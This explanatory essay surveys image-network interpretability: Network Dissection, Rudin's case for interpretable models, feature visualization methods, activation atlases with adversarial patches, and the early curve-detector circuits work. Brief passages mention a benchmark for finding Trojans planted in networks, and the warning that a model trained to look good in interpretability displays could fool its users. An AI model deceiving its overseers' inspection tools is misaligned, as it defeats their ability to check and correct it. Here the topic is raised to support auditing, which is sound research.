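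In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, even though, on average, people would have done better by copying the model.

The researchers then showed them a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment, which used prices closer to those in the rest of the United States.

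The effect did not appear in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. This suggested that the formula had distracted people from the odd apartment. The effect returned in the fourth experiment but essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

So a display can make people better at predicting a model but worse at noticing its errors, and success on one human-grounded test doesn't guarantee success on another. The participants were laypeople using a simple linear formula, and experts searching for faults might behave very differently. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the error they used in their test by reading the formula themselves and noticing how much it added to the price for bathrooms, which is closer to what a safety inspector would do than estimating prices is.

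### Scoring single units

A more direct way to check a claim that a unit detects lamps is to see whether the unit is active where the lamps are. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, did this for every unit in the convolutional layers they studied. They combined several image collections into one dataset, Broden, with labels for over a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, objects and parts of objects. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels.

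For each unit k, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. In each image x, the region above this level is M<sub>k</sub>(x), and the region that carries the label for concept c is L<sub>c</sub>(x). The score is the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area, or "intersection over union":

IoU<sub>k,c</sub> = Σ |M<sub>k</sub>(x) ∩ L<sub>c</sub>(x)| / Σ |M<sub>k</sub>(x) ∪ L<sub>c</sub>(x)|

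The vertical bars mean the number of pixels, and the sums are over the images. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 2,000, and 300 pixels are in both regions, the score is 300 / 2,700, or about 0.11.

Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its best score was above 0.04. This is a low bar, because if the unit and the lamps each cover 1,000 pixels, they need to overlap on only 77, and over 90% of what the unit marks could be something else. Those 77 pixels are still far more than the 5 or so expected by chance if each region covered 0.5% of the images. They report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

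Human raters also judged labels for the units that people had been able to interpret in AlexNet, an older image classifier. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there largely because Broden had few words for the simple patterns found in that layer.

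Bau and colleagues' most important experiment tested whether individual neurons are more meaningful than combinations of them. Earlier research had found that random combinations were just as meaningful. The experiment took the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and rotated them, replacing each unit with a random mixture of all 256. A rotation loses no information, and the next layer can undo it exactly, so the network classifies every image as before. But after the rotation, the units detected 80% fewer distinct concepts. This is good evidence that individual neurons were more interpretable than random mixtures, at least in this layer, and that accuracy can't serve as a measure of interpretability.

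The score is a limited test of understanding because it measures where a unit is active, but not how the rest of the network uses that activity. It can't match a unit to a concept that is missing from the dataset. Counting detectors also favours layers with more units. InceptionV1 came third of four architectures on this count, behind ResNet and VGG, although Olah and colleagues chose it because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful.

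### Why explain a black box at all?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thought much of this effort was misplaced. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that courts and hospitals should use models that people can read in the first place.

Rudin was discussing explanations that use a simpler model to approximate a complicated one. If such an explanation matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. So it must be wrong somewhere, and if it is wrong 10% of the time, a user can't tell which explanations to trust. Even an explanation that predicts the original's outputs well may give the wrong reasons. A model that predicts future arrests from age and criminal record will produce results that correlate with race, so an explanation based on race could predict those results accurately even though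 the model never uses race. Rudin thought the news organization ProPublica had made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions.

Saliency maps had a different defect: they left out too much. In one of Rudin's examples, the map explaining why a picture might show a Siberian husky looked essentially the same as the one explaining why it might show a flute.

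Rudin's alternative to COMPAS was a list of three rules found by the CORELS algorithm. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors. If clerks mistype each factor 1% of the time, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error.

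Rudin suggested that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could ban black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would make companies report how well interpretable models perform on the same task.

This is a strong argument about bail, but the problem there is mostly adoption, since the simple model exists and courts don't use it. Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it. The argument is much weaker where no readable model performs as well. Three rules are enough to predict arrests partly because somebody has already reduced each person's life to an age and a number of offences. Individual pixels in a photograph don't carry that kind of meaning, and nobody has a short list of rules that classifies ImageNet's images, so the proposed ban would not apply there.

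Rudin accepted that deep learning had brought major gains in computer vision, but argued that designers could build some forms of interpretability into those models without losing accuracy. Rudin also reported never having found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. Lipton had already worried about such arguments, because some of them seem to rule out any system that could match people on complex tasks, the kind of system that the safety agendas were about.

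### Rewriting the network as a program

For such systems, Daniel Filan of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, proposed a much more demanding standard in June 2018. He wanted tools that turn a trained network into something like pseudocode, an informal description of a program that developers can read without running it. CHAI announced the proposal in *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018).

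The pseudocode could use high-level steps such as "detect cats", as long as each step had pseudocode of its own, and so on until the pieces were small enough for a person to understand with pen and paper within an hour. Splitting a 256-layer network into "the first 128 layers" and "the last 128 layers" would not count, because neither half means anything to a reader.

The pseudocode also had to be faithful. Substituting it back, step by step, should recover the original network or something very close to it. If the two differed slightly, developers should probably deploy the reconstructed version, since they understand that one. For the three-pixel network described earlier, one faithful line would be enough: "return the size of the difference between the left and right pixels". Rudin had objected that a perfectly faithful explanation would make the original model redundant, but that was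 roughly Filan's goal.

One critic replied that for a system as capable as a human, the pseudocode would contain so many interacting modules that no team could understand it. Filan hoped that training could favour some simple, measurable property that makes networks easier to understand. Neither side had much evidence, because nobody had produced such pseudocode for a large network. The circuits researchers later studied small circuits and made claims about them that experiments could prove false.

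### Evaluation since then

Researchers still have no agreed standard for judging whether an explanation is right. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) observed that researchers had fixed or replaced many of the flawed methods, and argued that they should also work out what had allowed the flaws to arise. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) still called for standards and clearer concepts.

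Researchers still use the old tests, sometimes to support claims the tests can't justify. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight-randomization test to a new image classifier and found that its saliency maps changed a lot. The paper takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". But the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights, which is also true of the meaningless dots. Researchers now also study the evaluation methods themselves. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) audits benchmarks for Shapley values, a family of attribution methods that use a formula from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

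A more promising approach is to plant a fault in a network, so that researchers know in advance what a correct explanation should mention. Filan (2023) interviewed Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher, about a benchmark that tests whether interpretability tools can find Trojans hidden in a network. A Trojan is a planted fault, such as misclassifying any image that contains a certain small patch. Auditing games extend the idea by having one team plant the fault and another search for it. However, faults that arise on their own in training may be much harder to find than the ones people think to plant.

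## How does feature visualization work, and what did it show?

Bau and colleagues could identify a lamp detector only because people had already labelled the lamps in their dataset. Feature visualization needs no labels, because a person tries to tell from the generated picture what the unit responds to. But the simplest version produces pictures that are mostly noise. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert compared the known fixes, refined several of their own, and published a picture for every channel of InceptionV1 from mixed3a to mixed5b.

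### Changing the image instead of the weights

Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. If x is the image and h(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, the goal is to find the image with the highest activation:

x* = argmax<sub>x</sub> h(x)

Nobody can try every possible image, so the search starts from random noise and improves it in small steps. At each step, the computer works out how much the activation would rise if each pixel got slightly brighter. Together these rates form the gradient, ∇h(x), and the computer gets them from the same kind of backward pass through the network that it uses in training. It then moves every pixel a little in the direction that helps:

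x ← x + η ∇h(x)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Neuron A in the three-pixel network is active when the left pixel is brighter than the right one, and its gradient is 1, 0, −1. Suppose the starting noise is 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and η is 0.05. The first step gives 0.55, 0.6, 0.35, which raises the activation from 0.1 to 0.2. After ten steps the left pixel is at 1 and the right one is at 0, the limits of brightness. The middle pixel is still at 0.6 because its gradient is 0, but a person who hadn't seen the weights might wonder what role it played.

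If the noise makes the right pixel brighter than the left, A's activation is zero and no tiny change will alter it, so the gradient is zero and the search cannot start. The tutorial for Lucid, the group's open-source software library, avoids this by maximizing the neuron's sum before negative values are set to zero. In a real network, the gradient also changes as the image changes, so the computer must recalculate it at every step.

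The thing to maximize can be almost anything the network computes. *Feature Visualization* lists five options, using n for the layer, x and y for the position, z for the channel and k for the class:

| Target | Quantity to maximize | What the picture is meant to show |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | layer<sub>n</sub>[x, y, z] | What excites one detector at one position |
| Channel | layer<sub>n</sub>[:, :, z], over all positions | What excites that detector anywhere |
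| Layer | layer<sub>n</sub>[:, :, :]², over all positions and channels | Whatever the layer responds to strongly, as in DeepDream |
| Class score | pre_softmax[k] | Evidence for a label such as "banana" |
| Class probability | softmax[k] | An image the network labels "banana" with confidence |

Most of the published pictures use the channel option. It tends to fill the image with copies of the same thing, because every part of the image is near the centre of the area that some copy of the detector covers.

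Searching for an image that maximizes a class's score can give a quite different picture from searching for one that maximizes its probability. A network first computes a score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the only classes are banana and lemon, an image that scores 2 on both has a banana probability of 50%. Lowering the lemon score to −1 raises that probability to about 95%, although the image looks no more like a banana than before. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better pictures by maximizing scores. They say the standard explanation is that the search can raise a class's probability by lowering the other classes' scores, but they also suggest that softmax may simply make the search harder.

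### Why the simple version produces noise

Without further precautions, the search produces a kind of optical illusion for networks, an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that the unit responds to strongly. If the search runs long enough, something the unit really detects usually appears as well, but the noise still dominates, even with a carefully chosen learning rate.

*Feature Visualization* says that nobody fully understands where the patterns come from. An important cause seems to be that some layers skip positions as they move across the image. For example, a neuron might read three pixels in a row, move along by two, and read three more. Its windows cover pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 fall in two windows each, but pixels 2, 4 and 6 fall in only one. If the weights are all equal, the gradient is twice as large at every other pixel, and the search produces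 stripes that have nothing to do with what the neuron detects. In two dimensions the stripes become a checkerboard.

The noise also seems closely related to adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets them wrong. The search still finds an image that excites the unit, as intended, but these patterns don't occur in photographs, so they reveal little about how the unit normally behaves.

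Lucid's tutorial shows that the image with the highest activation is not necessarily the best picture. For unit 476 in mixed4a, 512 steps with no random movement of the image brought the Lucid objective to 2,420, although the search already used another remedy, the Fourier description explained below. Shifting the image by a pixel or two at every step gave 1,853, and much stronger random shifts, rotations and changes of size gave 1,196. These are single runs on one unit, but they suggest that about a quarter of the original score depended on patterns that stop working if the image moves slightly, and about half on patterns that do not survive the stronger changes.

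### Getting rid of the noise

One remedy is to penalize high frequencies, meaning patterns that change rapidly from pixel to pixel. The search then maximizes h(x) − λR(x), where R measures how rough the image is and λ sets how much roughness matters. Suppose R is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of ten pixels that alternates between black and white has a penalty of 9, while a smooth fade from black to white has a penalty of about 0.11. A single sharp edge has a penalty of 1, nine times that of the fade, so the method also discourages the edges that real objects have. Blurring the image at each step has a similar effect and the same drawback, although a filter that preserves edges helps a little.

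Another remedy, transformation robustness, is to move the image around at random before each step. The search then has to find an image that works on average over all these small changes:

x* = argmax<sub>x</sub> E<sub>τ</sub>[h(τ(x))]

In this formula τ is a random shift, rotation or change of size, and E<sub>τ</sub> is the average over such changes. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions gets little reward, while a dog's ear is still recognizable after moving three pixels. Even small movements are very effective at suppressing these position-dependent patterns.

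Researchers can also use a learned prior, which is a separate model of what real photographs look like. For example, they can train a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture, and then search over those numbers instead of pixels. This gives the most lifelike results.

The main technical contribution of *Feature Visualization* was a different way to represent the image during the search. Any image can be written as a sum of broad and fine waves, and the method adjusts the strength of each wave, called its Fourier coefficient, instead of the brightness of each pixel. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, but the coefficients are much closer to independent. Broad waves are also much stronger than fine ones in photographs, so the method rescales the coefficients to give all frequencies equal energy.

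A later port of the *Feature Visualization* code rescales each wave by dividing it by its frequency. A wave that repeats twice across the image is divided by 2, and one that repeats 50 times is divided by 50, so the same change to both coefficients alters the broad wave 25 times as much as the fine one. Colours need similar treatment, since red, green and blue tend to get brighter together. The researchers measured how the three colours vary in the training images and used the result to separate them into independent components.

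This kind of change is called preconditioning in optimization. The objective stays the same and every image remains possible, but the direction of steepest ascent changes. In Lucid's tutorial, 512 steps on unit 2 of mixed4a reached 809 when optimizing pixels and 1,191 when optimizing decorrelated Fourier coefficients, with everything else the same.

Faster progress may not be the whole explanation. When a landscape has many peaks, the one a search reaches can depend on where it starts and which direction counts as steepest. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) notes that, for neural networks in general, changing how an image is described changes the size of each peak's basin of attraction, the region from which a search ends up at that peak. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether their preconditioner only reached the usual peak sooner, because the ordinary search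 was still improving when they stopped it, however long they let it run.

### The full recipe

Putting the pieces together, someone who has the trained network could make one of the published pictures as follows.

1. Fill the Fourier coefficients with small random numbers. Lucent, a version of the software for the PyTorch programming library, uses a standard deviation of 0.01.
2. Convert the coefficients into pixels, undo the separation of the colours, and squeeze the values into the valid range.
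3. Add a border of 16 pixels, shift the image by up to 16 pixels, scale it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, shift it again by up to 8 pixels, and crop off the border.
4. Run the network and record the quantity to maximize.
5. Calculate the gradient all the way back to the Fourier coefficients, and adjust them with Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step for each number, at a learning rate of 0.05.
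6. Return to step 2 with a new random shift, scale and rotation, and stop after 2,560 rounds.

The recipe has no explicit penalty for roughness and no learned prior. It relies on random transformations and the Fourier description.

### How much help is too much?

Every constraint on the search favors some images over others, so part of the resulting picture may come from the constraint and not from the unit. *Feature Visualization* places the options on a spectrum. With no constraint, the search finds adversarial noise. The strongest constraint allows only real photographs, so the search amounts to finding the images in the dataset that activate the unit most.

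Real photographs contain not only the feature a unit responds to but also whatever usually appears with it. If a unit is active on photographs of people lifting dumbbells, it might respond to the dumbbell, the arm or the gym. Generating an image helps to separate these, because the search selects for an arm only if an arm raises the activation.

Feature visualization can expose a fault in a network. In *Inceptionism*, their work on DeepDream, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) generated images that a network would classify as dumbbells. The dumbbells in the images had muscular arms attached. The researchers guessed that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without somebody holding it. The constraint they used is unlikely to have produced the arms, because it only required the images to have statistics like those of natural images, with neighbouring pixels tending to match.

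The image of a dumbbell with an arm attached would have been much weaker evidence of what the network had learned if it had been made with a generator trained on photographs. The generator's training photographs might never have shown a dumbbell alone either, so the generator itself might have added the arm. The most realistic pictures are therefore not the most trustworthy ones. When the researchers validated InceptionV1's neurons, they deliberately avoided learned priors, such as a trained generator, so that the content of the pictures would be causally linked to the neurons. This made the pictures less realistic.

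### One picture is not enough

A search normally produces only one image that strongly activates a unit, and that image may show only part of what the unit responds to. For example, neuron C in the three-pixel network is active whenever the ends of the strip differ, but a single image shows only one way they can differ. The solution is to generate several images at once and reward differences between them.

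Comparing the images pixel by pixel would not work well, because two pictures of the same fur would count as different if the fur were in different places. Instead, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert borrowed a measure from artistic style transfer, the technique of redrawing one image in the style of another. For each image they compute a table G, called a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places:

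G<sub>i,j</sub> = Σ<sub>x,y</sub> layer<sub>n</sub>[x, y, i] · layer<sub>n</sub>[x, y, j]

The sum runs over all positions, so it doesn't matter where in the image something happens. Treating each table as one long vector, they add this diversity term to the objective:

C<sub>diversity</sub> = − Σ<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>b≠a</sub> (G<sub>a</sub> · G<sub>b</sub>) / (‖G<sub>a</sub>‖ ‖G<sub>b</sub>‖)

Here a and b stand for two of the images. The fraction is the cosine similarity of their tables, which is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if one image activates only a fur channel and the other only a grass channel. Because of the minus sign, similar images lower the total.

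Unit 143 in layer mixed4a shows why the diversity term is useful. The ordinary picture contains eyes and edges that curve downward, so it looks like the top of a dog's head and suggests that the unit detects dog heads. With the diversity term, some of the pictures have no eyes and one has edges that curve upward, but all of them have the texture of fur. The researchers checked this new description against photographs that excite the unit and found it broadly right. One of the photographs showed a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

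I can't easily think of a better short example of how to use these pictures, though a strict reader might want the check to go further.

 The first picture suggested a hypothesis, the extra pictures corrected it, and the photographs could have refuted it.

Higher in the network, the different versions can show different objects. For example, unit 9 in mixed5a responds to several kinds of ball that look quite different from one another. However, the diversity term pushes the images to differ, which can add things unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes, and may blend kinds of ball that a person would keep apart. Older methods that group real photographs before generating images can separate footballs from golf balls more naturally, but may be less helpful for predicting how the unit responds to unfamiliar data.

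### Cats, foxes and cars

Some units have no single description. The diverse pictures for unit 55 in mixed4e show cats and foxes, but also cars. Olah and colleagues returned to this neuron in 2020 and described it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They rejected the idea that it detects a subtle feature shared by cats and cars, because its pictures show eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate items. Neurons like this are called polysemantic, and the circuits researchers later attributed them to what they called superposition.

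*Feature Visualization* concluded that neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network, which is awkward for an approach that began by assuming a neuron is worth visualizing. Combinations of neurons might be better units, and the method can visualize them just as easily because it can maximize activity along any direction in a layer. *Feature Visualization* found that random directions often seemed interpretable too, though less often than single neurons, which broadly fits the rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues.

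Directions can be added together. Combining a "black and white" neuron with a "mosaic" neuron produced a black-and-white mosaic. But one image can't always activate two neurons as strongly as separate images can. In Lucid's tutorial, separate searches reached scores of 1,151 for one unit of mixed4a and 1,785 for another, a total of 2,936, while a search for one image that excited both reached 2,312.

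Feature visualization does not identify which directions in a network's activation space to examine. A layer with 500 channels has 500 neurons but infinitely many directions, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that they had "almost no clue" how to select meaningful ones, or whether particularly meaningful ones exist. They could show how a few directions interact, but hundreds interact in a real network.

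### From pictures to decisions

Feature visualization shows what activates a unit, but not whether the unit affected a particular decision. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, published four months later, combined feature visualization with attribution to address this.

It starts with a "semantic dictionary", which pairs each channel with its picture. Given a photograph of a dog, the program lists the most active channels at some position and shows a picture, such as a floppy ear or a snout, next to each activation value instead of just the channel's index. The dictionary uses pictures rather than words because words lose detail. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the droopiness and length of the ears and in what surrounds them, and labelling them all "floppy ear" would hide these differences.

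The next step is to estimate how much each channel contributed to the answer. If a<sub>i</sub> is a channel's activation and y is the score for a class, the contribution is roughly

a<sub>i</sub> × ∂y/∂a<sub>i</sub>

which is the simple attribution method from the three-pixel example, applied to channels instead of pixels. Suppose a floppy-ear detector has an activation of 3, and each extra unit of activation would add 0.2 to the score for "Labrador retriever". Its contribution is 0.6. Doing the same for a competing label shows which detectors favoured one answer over the other. The same calculation works between hidden layers, so a user can ask which earlier detectors contributed to the floppy ear.

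This quickly produces too much information, and even the list of channels is long. Adding up the contributions by position hides which detector was responsible, and adding them up by channel hides where it was active. The researchers therefore grouped neurons that tend to be active together, using non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of positions and channels as the product of two much smaller tables without negative numbers. With six groups, the 784 positions and 256 channels of mixed3a would need only 6,240 numbers instead of 200,704. The groups are easier to read, but they lose information, and each photograph needs its own groups.

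*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also considers how far to trust these displays. Some neurons don't mean the same thing from one image to the next, as the cat-and-car neuron shows. Attribution can also mislead, because credit can depend on the order in which features are detected. If a score rises only when a network detects both an ear and a snout, whichever comes second appears to deserve all the credit. The researchers thought attribution was reliable between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is almost linear. Across longer distances they relied on weaker support, their experience that results were fairly consistent for high-level features. They also said that training a model to look good in such displays could lead it to fool the people who use them.

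### A map made from a million images

The displays in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* cover one photograph at a time, and pictures of single neurons don't show how neurons work together. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) compared neurons to letters. Someone who knows all 26 letters still knows little about English, and would learn more by seeing which combinations form words.

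Researchers looked for common combinations of activations by running a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recording the activations of one layer at one random position in each. This gave a million lists of numbers, each with perhaps 512 entries. A program called UMAP laid the lists out on a flat map, keeping similar ones close together. The researchers drew a grid over the map, averaged the lists within each cell, and generated a picture for each average.

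They found it helpful to change the objective for these pictures. The usual way to visualize a direction v is to maximize the dot product h · v, where h is the list of activations at a position. But an image can score well on this by making h very large, even if h points somewhere else. They instead used

(h · v)<sup>n+1</sup> / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)<sup>n</sup>

which multiplies the dot product by the cosine of the angle between h and v, n times over. For example, let v be (1, 0). The activations (10, 10) have a dot product of 10 with v, and beat (8, 0), which has 8. With n = 2 their score falls to 5, while (8, 0) still gets 8 because it points in exactly the right direction. The researchers said they did not fully understand why some of their adjustments improved the pictures.

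On the map for mixed4c, a layer in the middle of the network, animal heads lead into fur, then legs and feet, then bare ground, beaches and water. Fruit is arranged mostly by colour. ImageNet has very few labels for people, but the map has a large region of them because they appear in so many photographs of hammers, bow ties and basketballs. Later layers are more specific. Sand and water are separate in mixed4c, but by mixed5b they are combined in a single cell that strongly supports the label "sandbar".

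The map can show only combinations that occur in the sampled photographs, averaging within a cell can hide something important, and the layout depends on UMAP's settings. Carter and colleagues also tried ordinary clustering methods and rejected them partly because the pictures looked worse and less interpretable to them. This is a reasonable way to design a display, but it means that a tidy map is not independent evidence that the network is tidy.

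### A baseball that turns a whale into a shark

The most convincing result came from maps of the activations that matter for particular labels. When Carter and colleagues compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one of the pictures on the shark side looked partly like a baseball. They suspected that a single detector was responding to both the red stitching on a baseball and the white teeth and pink mouth of a shark.

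If the network associates a baseball's stitching with a shark's teeth, a baseball should count as evidence for a shark. Pasting a small picture of a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's top answer to "great white shark". Enlarging the baseball changed the answer again, to "baseball". Both results would fit if the small baseball had just enough stitching to suggest teeth, while the large one was clearly a baseball.

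They found other faults in the same way. The network seemed to use its steam-locomotive detectors to recognize the shiny air tanks of scuba divers. It was also more likely to call a frying pan a wok if the picture included noodles, presumably because more of the woks in its training photographs contained them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, noodles in the corner of the picture fooled the network 45% of the time, and some other patches fooled it up to 93% of the time. OpenAI considered the noodles especially interesting because the network had relied on something that often appears with woks but doesn't define them, and a biased model might make the same kind of mistake about people.

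One altered whale image could be a fluke, so the researchers tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 training images of the relevant class. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about two out of five images, or about half when they chose the best corner and size for each image. A patch might also work by covering part of the whale, so they compared each one with a patch of random noise.

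This is better evidence than how a picture looks, because people used the pictures to predict a mistake that the network then made. It still doesn't measure how often such predictions come true. Carter and colleagues warned that not every comparison reveals a useful patch, that some of the pictures suggest patches with no effect, and that they had tested only one model. Patches that a computer designs to fool a network work far more reliably than the baseball, but a person thought of the baseball by looking inside the network.

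Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who had worked on feature visualization but not on the atlas, told WIRED in *Shark or Baseball?* (2019) that the atlas was a useful step but of limited use for now. He thought networks were growing faster than anyone's ability to interpret them.

### What a picture can establish

Olah and colleagues argued that feature visualization establishes a causal link, since the search added everything in the picture to make the neuron more active. If the search keeps producing curves, then curves themselves excite the neuron, not just something that often accompanies them in photographs. This is a strong point in the method's favour, but "everything" is slightly overstated. The grey middle pixel in the three-pixel example was left over from the noise, a learned prior can add details of its own, and the diversity term sometimes adds eyes.

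A picture also doesn't distinguish the parts that matter a lot from the parts that hardly matter. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* partially solves this for pictures of single neurons by letting the image become transparent. The program puts a different random background behind the image at every step and rewards transparency, so areas that make little difference to the neuron should fade away.

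A causal link also doesn't rule out other inputs that excite the neuron. *Curve Detectors* uses feature visualization as evidence for the causal claim that a neuron genuinely detects curves, and treats the claim that it responds to a wide variety of curves separately. To find out how a neuron behaves in practice, the researchers looked at photographs that excite it strongly and others that excite it moderately. Even several tests together could not exclude a rare second kind of input that also excites the neuron.

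A person also has to interpret the pictures. When Carter showed some of the atlas pictures to a class of seven-year-olds, they quickly recognized a dog's ear. This is encouraging, but people can also see patterns that aren't there. Olah told WIRED that in interpretability work "there's often this worry that maybe you're fooling yourself". Later experiments tested how much the pictures help people and whether someone could manipulate the pictures. *Feature Visualization* had said in 2017 that the method alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding of a network and would have to be combined with other tools.

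## What did the early circuits work claim?

Feature visualization can show what excites a neuron, but not how the earlier layers produce that response. Finding that out requires reading the weights, which Chris Olah began trying to do in 2018. By the middle of that year, according to the credits of *Curve Detectors*, Olah had noticed that InceptionV1 contains a family of neurons that respond to the same curve at different angles, and was making early plots of their responses. Gabriel Goh and Nick Cammarata, two colleagues at OpenAI, extended the work. Olah presented the main ideas in a 2019 keynote at VISxAI, a workshop on using visualization to explain AI. Olah and colleagues then set them out in the essay *Zoom In*, published in March 2020.

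The title refers to moments when a science began to study its subject in finer detail, as biology did when microscopes let people see cells. Most interpretability research looked for simple explanations of whole networks. Olah and colleagues wondered what would happen if people carefully studied single neurons, and even single weights, and spent thousands of hours tracing the connections. They expected a mess and were surprised by how much they could understand.

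### Three speculative claims

The essay makes three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits.
3. Similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

Olah and colleagues also claim that people can rigorously study and understand both features and circuits. This claim matters because a network could consist entirely of features that no person would recognize.

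Olah and colleagues called the claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form in much the same way as crystals, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong version of their view was worth stating even if part of it also proved wrong. They also meant the claims partly as advice about how to study networks. This makes the claims harder to refute, since treating features as fundamental might be useful even if it isn't quite true.

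The claim about features was already controversial. Some researchers almost took it for granted that networks contain meaningful neurons, while others thought that networks mostly respond to texture and that people had misread the neurons that seemed meaningful. Photographs alone often can't show whether a neuron detects dogs or only their fur, because the two nearly always appear together.

The word "directions" allows for neurons like the one that responds to both cats and cars, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because nobody can check every direction in a layer. A single direction may also be too small a unit. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes InceptionV1's family of curve detectors as one multidimensional feature that represents a curve's angle as a position on a circle.

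### Neurons that respond to curves

The essay's main example is a family of neurons in mixed3b, ten of which *Curve Detectors* examines in detail. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, most strongly at one angle. As the curve rotates away from that angle, the neuron's activation falls and a neighbouring member of the family becomes active. The neurons respond slightly more when the two sides of the curve are different colours, and when small lines stick out from it like the teeth of a comb. Nobody knows why they respond to these small lines, but one guess is that curves in photographs often have perpendicular lines attached, as wheels have spokes.

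Curves were a shrewd choice of feature to study. Almost everyone accepted that networks contain edge detectors, but many people doubted that they contain detectors for ears or faces, and curves fall somewhere in between. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons that detect them are close enough to the input that a person can trace their connections back to the pixels.

A curve detector in mixed3b gets most of its input from simpler curve and line detectors in the previous layer. It is part of a 5 by 5 convolution, so it has 25 weights for each channel in that layer, one for each position in a small square. For an earlier curve detector with the same orientation, the large positive weights form a curve of that orientation across the square. The weights around them are small and negative, or close to zero.

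A simplified version shows why this pattern amounts to an algorithm. Suppose the neuron detects arches. Five of the 25 weights, arranged in an arch, are 1, and the rest are 0. An earlier detector activates at 0.8 wherever it finds a short piece of suitable curve. The neuron also adds a constant of −2 to its sum.

- With a complete arch in the picture, the earlier detector is active at all five positions. The sum is 5 × 0.8 − 2 = 2.
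- If only three pieces of the arch are present, the sum is 3 × 0.8 − 2 = 0.4, a weak response to an imperfect curve.
- A single piece gives 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, which the neuron replaces with zero.
- An earlier detector for upside-down arches has weights of −1 at the same five positions. If it is active at all of them, the sum is −4 − 2 = −6, so the neuron is as far as possible from becoming active.

The calculation checks, at each point along the arch, whether the picture contains a piece of curve that fits there. It adds up the pieces that fit and subtracts any that bend the wrong way. The real weights are subtler than this, because an earlier detector whose angle differs slightly from the later one's often has larger weights on the side of the curve where it fits better.

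The pattern of weights also rotates with the neuron's preferred angle. Olah and colleagues call this equivariance, and it saves a lot of work because someone who understands one curve detector more or less understands the whole family.

This picture is simplified in two ways. The network computes the connection in two steps, and the researchers multiplied the steps together, ignoring the point between them where the network replaces negative values with zero. There are also many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

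### Seven arguments

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. The arguments don't depend on anything specific to curves, and the researchers recommend them as a general toolkit.

| Argument | What the researchers did or found | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Searching for images that excite the neurons reliably produced curves | Causal, because the search keeps changes that raise the activation |
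| Dataset examples | ImageNet pictures with strong activations contained curves at the expected angle, while moderate activations went with flatter or tilted ones | Correlational |
| Synthetic examples | Drawings of curves excited the neurons near the expected angle, and straight lines and sharp corners did not excite them strongly | Causal, because the researchers controlled what changed |
| Joint tuning | As they rotated a picture, one detector gradually became inactive and the next became active | Causal, for the same reason |
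| Implementation | They could read a curve-detecting algorithm from the incoming weights | A description of the mechanism, without an experiment |
| Use | The later neurons that rely on curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other curved things | A description of the connections, without an experiment |
| Handwritten circuit | They set weights by hand to carry out the algorithm, and the result behaved much like the original | A test of whether the algorithm is enough to produce the behaviour |

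Olah and colleagues explicitly claim a causal link only for feature visualization, but synthetic examples and joint tuning are also experiments. All three concern what activates the neuron. None of the seven arguments tests whether removing the curve detectors would change the network's final answer.

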